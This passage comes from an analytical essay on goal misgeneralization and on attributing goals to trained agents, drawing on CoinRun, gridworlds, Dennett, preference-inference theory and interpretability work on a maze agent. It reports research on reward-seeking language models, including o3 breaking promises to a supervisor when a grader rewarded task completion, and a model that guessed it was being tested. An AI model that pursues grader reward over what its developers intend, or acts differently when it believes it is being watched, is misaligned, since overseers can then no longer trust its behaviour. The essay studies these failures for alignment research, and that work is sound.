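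Butlin's explanation of Q-learning, a common training method, shows how an action that never pays can still become valuable. The method keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and it corrects the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the best action there and $\gamma$ discounts later reward. Picking up a key gives $R = 0$, but it leads to a situation in which opening a chest is possible, so its estimated value rises anyway. If the chest is 20 steps away and $\gamma = 0.999$, the key comes to be worth $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$ of a chest. Langosco and colleagues used their actor-critic method instead, but their critic's estimates pass credit back in a similar way.

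A defender of the historical view can say that the agent's goal was always to open chests and that it was mistaken about the means. Training favoured picking up keys because keys opened chests. But picking up keys was also one of the causal steps that training favoured, like the antelope's extra oxygen, and nothing in the causal history makes the last step the goal and the earlier ones only means. Butlin's emphasis on reward does favour opening chests as the goal, but it would favour the rewarded outcome in every case, whatever the agent had come to pursue.

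The game displays the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the picture. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys and left the remaining chests unopened. As with the frog and the pellet, what counts as a mistake here depends on which goal we ascribe. If the agent's goal was to open chests, it made two mistakes, because it needed no more keys and the displayed keys were not in the maze. If its goal was to collect keys, it made only the second mistake. If its goal was to reach anything that looked like a key, it chose the right target but could not reach it.

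### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues designed Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield, and the score does not change. Monsters chase the agent and have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot rely on outrunning them. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

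Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the others 100 times. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them. Later in the test, these agents had often destroyed every monster, but they kept collecting many shields and neglected apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. According to the page that accompanies the paper, the 100-step agents collected almost nothing but apples once the monsters were gone.

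In CoinRun, every reward in training came from touching a coin at the end of a level, so the rewards fitted both goals. Here, as Shah and colleagues emphasize, the training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. The agent ate some apples and earned points for them but never earned a point for picking up a shield, so anyone who read the record could work out that shields earn no reward. Training, however, adjusts a policy according to how well its actions turn out, without inferring from the record what earns reward. A policy of always preferring shields turned out well because monsters were nearly always present.

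The rival goals also form a range. At one end the agent wants shields only while there are monsters, and at the other it always prefers them to apples. Let $w$ be the share of monster-free steps that an agent spends on shields. If an agent loses $c$ apples for each such step and an episode has $m$ monster-free steps, it loses

$$L(w) = w\,c\,m$$

apples in that episode. Suppose that $c = 0.02$, that a 25-step training episode has 0.25 monster-free steps on average, and that a 200-step test has 150. (These figures are illustrative.) An agent with $w = 1$ then loses 0.005 apples per training episode and 3 in the test. With $w = \tfrac12$ it loses half as many in each. Differences this small give training little reason to favour any particular value of $w$, so this is an approximate tie among a continuum of goals.

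The agents with 25-step training fell between the extremes. They collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples than the most misdirected agent would have, but did not come close to the agents with longer training. These are averages, so individual agents may have been nearer to one end. The historical view is hard to apply to an agent in between. If the agent's goal is to eat apples and avoid monsters, then on this view the goal is the same for every value of $w$, and the agents differ in competence. If the goal is to collect shields, because training reinforced that too, the record of reward does not determine whether the goal covers monster-free grids, or how strongly, so an interpreter has to watch what the agent does there.

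### An agent that changes its own history

Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, has no separate test at all. An agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down in a 10-by-10 grid that holds at most ten trees, and it learns continuously without the grid ever being reset. When $n$ trees are standing and there are fewer than ten, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

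The chance that a new tree appears is about 0.29 with nine trees on the grid, 0.17 with three, and one in a million with none. An agent can therefore keep harvesting if it leaves enough trees standing, but if it chops them all, it may wait a very long time for another.

At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid was usually full. As it learned to chop, its reward rose and the trees thinned out. It kept chopping even when only one to three were left, and most of the 256 copies of the grid it was running in lost all their trees. After a long period of almost no reward, the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recovered. Eventually it chopped readily when seven or more trees were standing and hardly at all when there were fewer. In other runs the minimum probability was set to zero, and the trees never came back.

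Just before the collapse, the agent's whole history was consistent with every goal from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible, because it had been so clumsy that getting faster was always an improvement by any of these goals. The agent's own skill then created a situation in which the goals required different behaviour, without any change by an experimenter. The results of that situation became part of its training.

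If the goal is greater cumulative reward, as Butlin's account suggests, the agent had one goal throughout and became better at achieving it. This answer is definite, but it makes felling the last trees look like incompetence, although the agent was very good at felling trees. Alternatively, the goal could change with the training. Some philosophers of biology say that only recent selection determines a function, which is why a penguin's flippers are not for flying. But an agent that learns continuously has no obvious point at which its recent training begins. Just after the collapse, the rewards in a long enough period of its past would mostly be for chopping faster, while a short period would contain almost no rewards.

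### The coin machine in Panama

A thing's function can also change while the thing itself stays the same. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes a "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A genuine quarter puts it into a certain physical state, which we might say means "US quarter here". If a metal slug puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. Someone then ships the device to Panama, where people use it to accept quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and material. Although nothing inside the device has changed, its new use means that the same state now means "quarter-balboa here", and an American quarter that triggers it causes an error.

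Dennett thinks that when more than one account of what something is for has good support, there is no fact of the matter about which is correct. He applies this to meanings in frogs and people as well as in machines. He imagines a tribe that calls an explosive marsh gas "glug". They know no chemistry, and all the gas they have met was methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, Dennett thinks nothing in their past or their dispositions makes this correct or mistaken.

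A trained agent could also be put to a new use without being changed, like the two-bitser moved to Panama. A games company might take the CoinRun network, with its weights frozen, and use it to check that new levels without coins have a clear route to the end. Running to the end would then be what the company wanted, and a detour to a stray coin would be a fault. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a related point about language models, which first learn to predict the next word and are then trained further to give answers that users like. It compares them to a product that began as a wallpaper cleaner and later acquired another function. But further training changes a model's weights and therefore what it does, while the two-bitser works the same way in Panama as it did before.

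A pair of identical networks poses a harder problem for a historical theory of goals. We could repeat the original CoinRun training with the same initial weights, levels and random draws, but change one line of the program so that it gives a reward of 10 when the character reaches the place beside the end wall, whether or not a coin is there. Every training level has a coin there, so both programs give the same reward at the same step. The reward enters the update only as a number, through $\hat{A}_t$, so every update is the same and the two runs end with identical weights. Yet one agent got its rewards for touching coins and the other for reaching the end. If the source of the reward determines the goal, two networks that will behave identically in every possible level have different goals.

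Defenders of teleological theories already accept a stranger result about Davidson's "Swampman", an exact replica of Davidson that forms by chance when particles collide in a swamp. Most teleological theories imply that Swampman has no beliefs or desires because he has no history, and Butlin agrees that he would not at first be an agent. One can defend such results by pointing out that many ordinary facts depend on history, such as whether a banknote is real or a perfect forgery. But knowing which program supplied the agent's reward does not help anyone predict where the agent will run, just as knowing which note came from the mint does not help anyone predict how the two notes will burn.

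The difference between the programs does matter to the people who wrote them. When the agent runs past a coin, it fails the designers who rewarded coins and satisfies those who rewarded reaching the end. The history of reward therefore sets a definite standard of success wherever the reward itself is definite. In Monster Gridworld, too, apples and collisions determine the score regardless of how the agent values shields. That standard can reasonably be called the agent's goal in the sense that telling the time is the goal of a stopped clock. It is not what the agent is pursuing, if what an agent pursues has to explain why it went one way and not the other.

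The historical view has a better chance of settling the goal of the two mice that ignored the blue channel, because their behaviour fits both ascriptions. Every rewarded line was both white and bright in red and green, and the reward depended on touching the object, not on its colour. A causal account of selection therefore does not favour white. The designers' intention would favour it if they had wanted white lines in particular, but then what they wanted would break the tie, rather than anything the reward did to the mice.

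## What behaviour outside training shows about the goal

An agent's behaviour in unfamiliar levels might show what goal it is pursuing, even if its reward history does not. When a CoinRun agent runs past a coin that has been moved, most observers conclude that its goal was always to reach the end of the level. Shah and colleagues write that their agent "has a misgeneralized goal of reaching the end of the level", although by their own definition it had both that goal and the goal of getting the coin during training. There are at least three ways to interpret the test.

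On the discovery view, the test reveals a goal the agent already had during training. The premises are that a goal is something in the agent that explains its behaviour, and that the same agent ran the last training levels and the first test levels. So if the goal of reaching the end of the level explains the test runs, it explains the training runs too.

On the usefulness view, there was no fact before the test about whether the agent's goal was the coin or the end of the level. A goal ascription is a tool for prediction, and one is better than another only if it better predicts the behaviour people care about. Until someone moved the coin, "coin" and "end" predicted that behaviour equally well. The test gave people new behaviour to predict, and "end" became the more useful ascription.

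On the pattern view, a goal is just the whole pattern of an agent's dispositions. A goal ascription is true if it fits that pattern well, including what the agent would do in levels nobody has built. The CoinRun agent therefore had the end of the level as its goal before the test, but only because "end" summarizes its dispositions much better than "coin" does. If neither had summarized them well, there would have been no further fact about its goal to discover.

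Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold something close to the pattern view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They adopt Dennett's intentional stance, and the predictions that support an ascription include some about situations that never arise.

### The weights were already fixed

The best argument against indeterminacy in CoinRun starts from the fact that the researchers stopped training before they moved the coin:

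1. Nothing in the network changed between the end of training and the test.
2. The weights determine how probable each action is, given any image.
3. So the agent was already disposed to run past moved coins before anyone moved one.
4. An agent that is disposed to run past coins it can see, and to head for the end of the level, has the end as its goal and not the coin.
5. So the agent already had that goal, and the tie was only in the evidence.

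Someone with the agent's weights and enough time could have calculated by hand how it would respond to a moved coin, before any such level existed. Because the agent samples its moves, the weights determine only the probabilities and not the course of a particular run. But a goal ascription has to fit those probabilities.

The argument is especially awkward for the usefulness view. Suppose the researchers copy the network and test only the copy. The copy runs past the coin, which gives people a reason to say that its goal is the end of the level. It would be strange to say that the original, which has the same weights, still has no definite goal. A defender of the usefulness view can reply that the test makes "end" the more useful ascription for both networks. That reply is reasonable, but it amounts to the pattern view, because it makes the original's goal depend on what the original would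 do in a level it has never met.

The argument works only if the weights stay fixed during testing. Armstrong and colleagues' coin-seeking agent continued to learn in the test environment, though it received no reward information there. When it went back for a coin, it may have been acting on a disposition acquired from the test levels, so its success does not show what goal it had when its ordinary training ended.

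### What fixed weights leave open

The fourth step is the doubtful one. The weights determine what the agent will do, but not which of its behaviour is pursuit of a goal and which is a mistake. Because of its weights, the agent also tends to land on a buzzsaw when an enemy hides it from view, but nobody concludes that the agent wants to do that. Likewise, someone who reliably forgets to carry a digit will get sums wrong but is still trying to add. Running past the coin might also be a reliable mistake.

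There are good reasons to think the agent was not pursuing the coin. It moved as skilfully as before, and it ran past coins in plain sight. But these are reasons for interpreting the agent's dispositions in a certain way, and they do not come from the fixed weights.

Dispositions can also conflict. The maze-solving mouse's weights were just as fixed, and they disposed it to go to the cheese in some mazes and not in others. Smith and colleagues describe a similar conflict in Gemini, Google's language model, where the same weights produced two patterns. When its standing instructions said it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. When they gave it fictional roles from a test of honesty, a single message telling it to stop role-playing and describe itself almost always made it say again that it was Google's model.

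Smith and colleagues think the Qwen instructions changed what Gemini believed, while the fictional roles only led it to play a part. They doubted that Gemini was simply obeying its instructions, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Their conclusion may be right, but they needed several further comparisons to reach it, and it concerns how the model's dispositions in different contexts relate to each other.

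An interpreter must also decide which situations count. A 64-by-64 image with three colour channels and 256 levels of brightness in each can take

$$256^{64 \times 64 \times 3} = 256^{12{,}288} \approx 10^{29{,}592}$$

forms, and nearly all of them look like static on a television. The CoinRun agent has a disposition for every one. If they all counted equally, its goal would depend almost entirely on how it responds to static. Any sensible interpreter considers only images that could come from the game, but that restriction isn't written in the weights.

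In CoinRun the restriction is harmless, because the agent heads right in nearly any collection of playable levels. In the maze it could affect which goal an interpreter ascribes, because the mouse reaches the cheese less often when the cheese is far from the corner. An interpreter who considered mostly such mazes might favour "corner", while one who considered mostly mazes with the cheese near the corner would favour "cheese".

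Finally, every test leaves some goals that fit the result equally well, as the passable wall did with "reach the rightmost point" and "keep moving right". If a further level would separate two such goals, the argument from fixed weights is correct that the agent is already disposed to behave one way or the other, and only the evidence is missing. The argument cannot help to choose between goals that predict the same behaviour on every level.

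Some of the ties that remain after every test are trivial. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the cupboard or in his coat pocket, but that casts no doubt on whether he believes it is at home. A tie between "the end of the level" and "the last few steps of the level" would be equally harmless. Ties matter more when two ascriptions give the agent quite different desires, along with different beliefs that make both fit the same behaviour.

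### The end of the level, or the coin in the wrong place

An agent that runs right might want the end of the level, or it might want the coin and take it to be at the end. The seven-cell corridor shows how the two can be exchanged. The coin is in cell 0 and the agent is in the middle. Let $v_e$ be the value it places on reaching the right-hand end, $v_c$ the value it places on the coin, and $q$ the probability it gives to the coin being on the right. Going right is then worth $v_e + q v_c$ to the agent and going left is worth $(1-q)v_c$, so it should go right when

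$$\frac{v_e}{v_c} > 1 - 2q.$$

If the agent believes what the picture shows, $q$ is 0, and going right means it values the end more than the coin. If $q$ is 0.4, it only needs to value the end a fifth as much as the coin. If $q$ is above 0.5, it can go right without valuing the end at all. One run to the right is therefore evidence about the agent's belief and desire in combination. An interpreter who knew one of them could draw a conclusion about the other.

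Smith and colleagues make the same point with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two helps to predict the third. Most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, so an observer can usually assume an animal's desires and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a trained network, the observer often knows only the actions.

More tests can help, because evidence ought to change a belief. Someone who thinks her keys are in her coat will stop searching it once she has emptied the pockets. One agent jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. An interpreter who maintains that the agent wanted the coin has to say that it thought the coin was somehow in the wall. When an agent ran through the passable end wall, the interpreter would have to say that it expected a coin further on.

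After each such test, the interpreter has to ascribe a more stubborn belief to the agent, ending with the belief that the coin is always further right, whatever the picture shows. That belief has the same effect in every level as a desire to go right. But there is little reason to call it a belief if nothing the agent could see would change it. This rules out the idea that the agent was looking for the coin in the wrong place, at least for agents that ignore coins as consistently as these did.

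A less obvious mistaken belief, about what the coin does rather than where it is, fits the tests better. Perhaps the agent wanted to complete the level and believed that reaching the end completed it. Every training level supported that belief, and an agent that held it would have no reason to collect a coin in plain sight.

### Preferences and ways of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this trade-off in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about how a machine could work out what people want, but the mathematics applies to any policy. It shows that even knowing an agent's entire policy does not determine the agent's preferences, so the result also bears on the argument from fixed weights.

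They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and limitations, including its false beliefs. A pair is compatible with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. In the corridor, the policy "always step right" is compatible with all of these pairs:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
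|---|---|
| To reach the right-hand end | Chooses the best action |
| To stay away from the right-hand end | Chooses the worst action |
| Nothing | Steps right whatever it wants |
| To step right at this moment, for its own sake | Chooses the action with the most immediate reward |
| To touch the coin | Heads for where coins lay in training |

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Amin and Singh's remedy, observing the agent in more environments, works if the agent is ideally rational. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it may not help when the agent's rationality is unknown, since all five planner-reward pairs in the table predict the same steps in every environment.

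An obvious response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Anyone who has a compatible pair can calculate the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra instruction, of length at most $c$. Anyone who has the policy can write down the pair on which the agent wants nothing and simply follows that policy, $(p_\pi, 0)$, with another short instruction. So for every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

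$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; K(p, R) + 2c.$$

No description of the agent can be much simpler than saying that it wants nothing, or that it wants to do exactly what it does at each moment.

Negating both the reward and the planner also takes very little code. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether a person wants to be healthy and plans fairly well, or wants to be ill and plans in a way that usually defeats this aim, because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

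Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible descriptions of people are more complex than the absurd ones, because they must include the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is less convincing for a CoinRun agent, whose sensible description might be quite short. The result about minus signs holds for both people and CoinRun agents in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though it could fail in a language invented to give the sensible pair a one-letter name.

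The corridor calculation with an unknown rate of mistakes had the same weakness, because "coin" and "end" were its only candidates. Suppose an interpreter adds the left-hand end as a third possible goal. After $n$ steps to the right, the average probabilities under "right-hand end" and "left-hand end" are

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^n\,d\varepsilon = \int_0^1 \varepsilon^n\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

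An agent that wants to go right and almost never errs behaves just like one that wants to go left and almost always errs, so however long the agent keeps going right, its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

To get around this problem, an interpreter needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern the reward or the planner and can't be derived from observation alone. Moving the coin can provide evidence against the coin being the agent's goal only if the agent tends to do better than chance by its own goal, keeps its skill in the new level, and perceives the coin where the image shows it. Under these assumptions, moving the coin changes only which actions would serve each goal. Researchers can partly check the agent's skill by watching it dodge enemies, but they have to assume the rest.

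There is a reason to assume that an agent does better than chance. If a network heads right in every level, it is hard to see what it would mean to say that it really wants to go left. Lewis's account of desire includes a similar requirement, that an interpretation must give the agent good reasons for what it does. Someone who accepts the pattern view can therefore dismiss the pairs with minus signs as a perverse use of the word "want". Interpretations that attribute false beliefs to the agent are harder to dismiss, because ordinary agents often have false beliefs.

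### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Knowing an AI system's goal does not make its behaviour in a new setting predictable either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an observer knows the system's goal and that the system always chooses what best serves that goal according to its model of the world. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer has watched it. They then ask which of the system's choices the observer can predict in other settings.

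In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is to produce as many good outcomes as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart. Two types have a certain level of blood pressure, $Z = 1$, and the other three have $Z = 0$. The hospital considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to $Z = 1$. Each pair in the table gives the outcome with treatment 0 and then with treatment 1, where 1 is a good outcome. Models A and B are two views of the world that the AI might have.

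| Patient type | $Z$ without the drug | Outcomes without the drug | With the drug, on model A | With the drug, on model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Models A and B are both correct about patients who do not take the drug, and with either model the AI prefers treatment 1 for those patients. For patients who take the drug, the AI would choose treatment 1 with model A and treatment 0 with model B. Its earlier behaviour does not show which model it has.

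The earlier behaviour still narrows the possibilities. The drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at that level, and among them treatment 1 produces an extra good outcome for type 1, an advantage of 0.2 over all patients. The remaining 60% might all do better with either treatment. The advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 must therefore lie between

$$0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.$$

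This range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure and the known advantage were still 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two are equivalent when the AI is choosing between two treatments. When there are three, an observer might be able to rule out the most dangerous treatment without knowing which of the other two the AI will choose, and that may be enough for safety.

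They also prove that watching a system in several settings where it is grounded narrows the range. If the system learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure will be different, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

If the agent in CoinRun wanted to complete the level, its training produced the same kind of tie. The beliefs "touching the coin completes it" and "arriving at the end completes it" led to the same correct predictions throughout training, so the training runs are consistent with the whole range of possibilities.

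The main results assume that the observer knows what the AI wants, which is in doubt in goal misgeneralization. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider a medical AI whose own standard for a good outcome only resembles the intended one. If the observer knows nothing about the resemblance, past behaviour places no limit on what the AI will prefer. If at least 90% of outcomes that are good by the intended standard are also good by the AI's own, the range in the example widens from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.64 and 0.82. An observer who sees only the treatments and how their outcomes rate by the intended standard cannot measure that 90%, so the figure has to come from another source.

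### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behaviour, one way to tell them apart is to change a belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as though it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines just as persistently when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

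Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model can learn new claims from documents. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to distinguish two goals. One is to do what users or developers want, and the other is to do what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. They call the second goal reward-seeking and compare it to the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. The two goals call for the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Adding more kinds of training task may not distinguish them, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on the new tasks too.

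Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well for detecting reward-seeking, because the model may believe the prompt is a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model that sided with users against a grader's stated preference. The model wrote in its reasoning that graders would reward siding with users. Its choice looked like loyalty to users, but it came from reward-seeking combined with the belief that the prompt was a test.

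The researchers therefore trained models on many invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented fictional claims as true. The documents described what various authorities preferred but never how AI models behaved, so a model could not simply imitate behaviour it had read about. Most of the preferences were about matters of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

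One new belief was not enough. If a model reads that the grader likes double quotation marks and begins to use them, it may have inferred that users like them too. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave each model two opposed beliefs. In one copy, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another authority $D$ prefers its opposite, and in a second copy the preferences are the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

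$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the other authority, and about zero for one that ignores both.

They applied the method to four saved stages of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a reinforcement learning run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Besides the grader, the authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European laws. They retrained 36 copies of each stage, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew from the early to the late stage, while the gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of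 the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

Another experiment made honesty conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
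|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model mostly did what the documents said the grader rewarded, whichever side the leadership was on. The 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty caused the larger change. Both sets of documents lowered the early model's rate well below where it had started. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty and promises made all the models somewhat more honest.

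They also tested the method on models whose goals they thought they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority in every comparison. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The gaps were also larger for two models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety organization, had taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one point of style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

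These experiments partly avoid the trade-off between belief and desire. If the late o3 model wanted to obey the leadership, both copies must have believed that the leadership wanted whatever the grader rewarded, even though each had read thousands of documents that said the opposite. Reward-seeking is a better explanation, provided the models believed what they read.

Smith and colleagues warn that training a model on invented documents does not guarantee that it will believe them. Models are less likely to believe implausible claims, and researchers have to check for belief afterwards, as they would with any other model. Højmark and colleagues found that their models could state the new facts when asked but did not always recall them while working on a task. Such failures would normally shrink the gap, so they cast more doubt on a finding of no reward-seeking than on a finding of some.

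They could matter more for the trend over training. If later stages of o3 absorbed documents better, a small preference for the grader would look like a growing one. The flat results for the other authorities only partly rule this out, because better absorption would not enlarge a gap that was already near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none adequately explains the trend.

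The method also changes the model being studied, whereas the CoinRun experiments changed the level and kept the agent's weights fixed. The results therefore come from altered copies, and applying them to the original model assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. The researchers did not test this assumption by comparing the models before and after on a broad range of unrelated tasks.

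The experiments don't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both, since both kinds of model follow the grader while it is monitoring them. A new set of documents might distinguish the two by describing a grader that still scores every answer but whose scores no longer affect anything. A model should then keep following the grader only if it wants approval for its own sake. If it did continue, researchers would still have to check that it believed the scores had no effect.

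## Whether the inside of the network settles the goal

Højmark and colleagues changed what a language model believed by training it further, so every model they tested was an altered copy. In a small network, researchers can change a single number while the network runs, without changing its weights, to study what the network represents and how that affects its actions. If two goals fit an agent's behaviour equally well, but the agent represents only one of the targets and uses that representation to guide its actions, an interpreter might have a reason to ascribe that goal.

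The maze-solving mouse is the best-studied case. It reached the cheese in most but not all test mazes, and its behaviour did not show whether it was weighing the cheese against the corner or switching between them.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the mouse's network produces 32,768 numbers, called activations, divided into 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through pictures of these grids and found eleven channels that tracked the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations moved when the cheese moved.

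A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Otherwise, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

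Across 200 mazes, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the action in 11% of cases, so the channels also carry some other information. The 40% does not measure how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, because the new position may lie down the same corridor as the old one. In the examples the researchers show, the mouse went to the new position if it was near the top right and ignored it if it was far away, much as it treats real cheese.

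Another measurement gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping in the eleven channels' values from a second maze changed the probabilities by 1.26% when that maze's cheese was in a random place, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's position mattered only for the channels that tracked it, and even then most of the effect remained when the position was the same. Mini and colleagues concede that this is weaker than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's position. They add that an average can hide large changes at a few important squares.

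They also edited the channels by hand. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse walk to the corresponding place in the maze and ignore the real cheese. The further a place was from the path to the top right corner, the harder it was to send the mouse there.

To compare edits, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated a score for each square,

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

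where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$ of the direct path and $t$ is the number of steps. The score is an average probability per step, so small differences add up. At a constant 0.647 per step, a mouse has about a 0.00017 chance of walking a 20-step path without a wrong move. At 0.695 the chance is about four times as high. Those were the average scores in 13-by-13 mazes for editing channel 55 alone and for editing all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

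### Represented, used or wanted

The swaps and edits show that the network represents where the cheese is and that this representation influences its actions. It is less clear whether they show that the mouse *wants* the cheese. Editing channel 55 resembles moving the pin on a map that a courier is following. She will drive to the wrong house because she now has a false belief about the address, but she still wants to deliver the parcel.

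A second intervention supports this comparison. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the mouse ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese. In many mazes the mouse behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. It therefore seems closer to a belief that there is cheese in a particular place than to a general appetite for cheese, which should have worked wherever the cheese was.

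A mouse that avoided cheese would also need to represent where the cheese was, and editing its channels to mark a square would drive it away from that square. The actual mouse approaches the marked square, which suggests wanting. Approaching the mark is still a disposition, but an experimenter can isolate it by changing the mark while keeping the image and the weights the same. The method also helps with the mazes in which the mouse goes to the corner. If channel 55 marks the cheese correctly in such a maze, a mistake about where the cheese is would be a poor explanation of the mouse's route.

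Mini and colleagues did not find corresponding channels for the corner, but they made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version altered to let the mouse get further into the corner. The table summarizes the effects of the top-right and cheese vectors.

| Intervention | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on heading for the cheese |
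| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |

The researchers suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that adding the vector raises that priority. If so, subtracting the vector should lower it, but it did not.

The mouse may have the corner as a goal even though the only known channels are for the cheese. There may be corner channels that nobody has found, and the mouse may not need any. The network has to keep track of the cheese because it moves from maze to maze, but the corner is always in the same direction, so a general tendency to go up and right could take the mouse there without any marker for the corner.

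### Judging an agent by its own map

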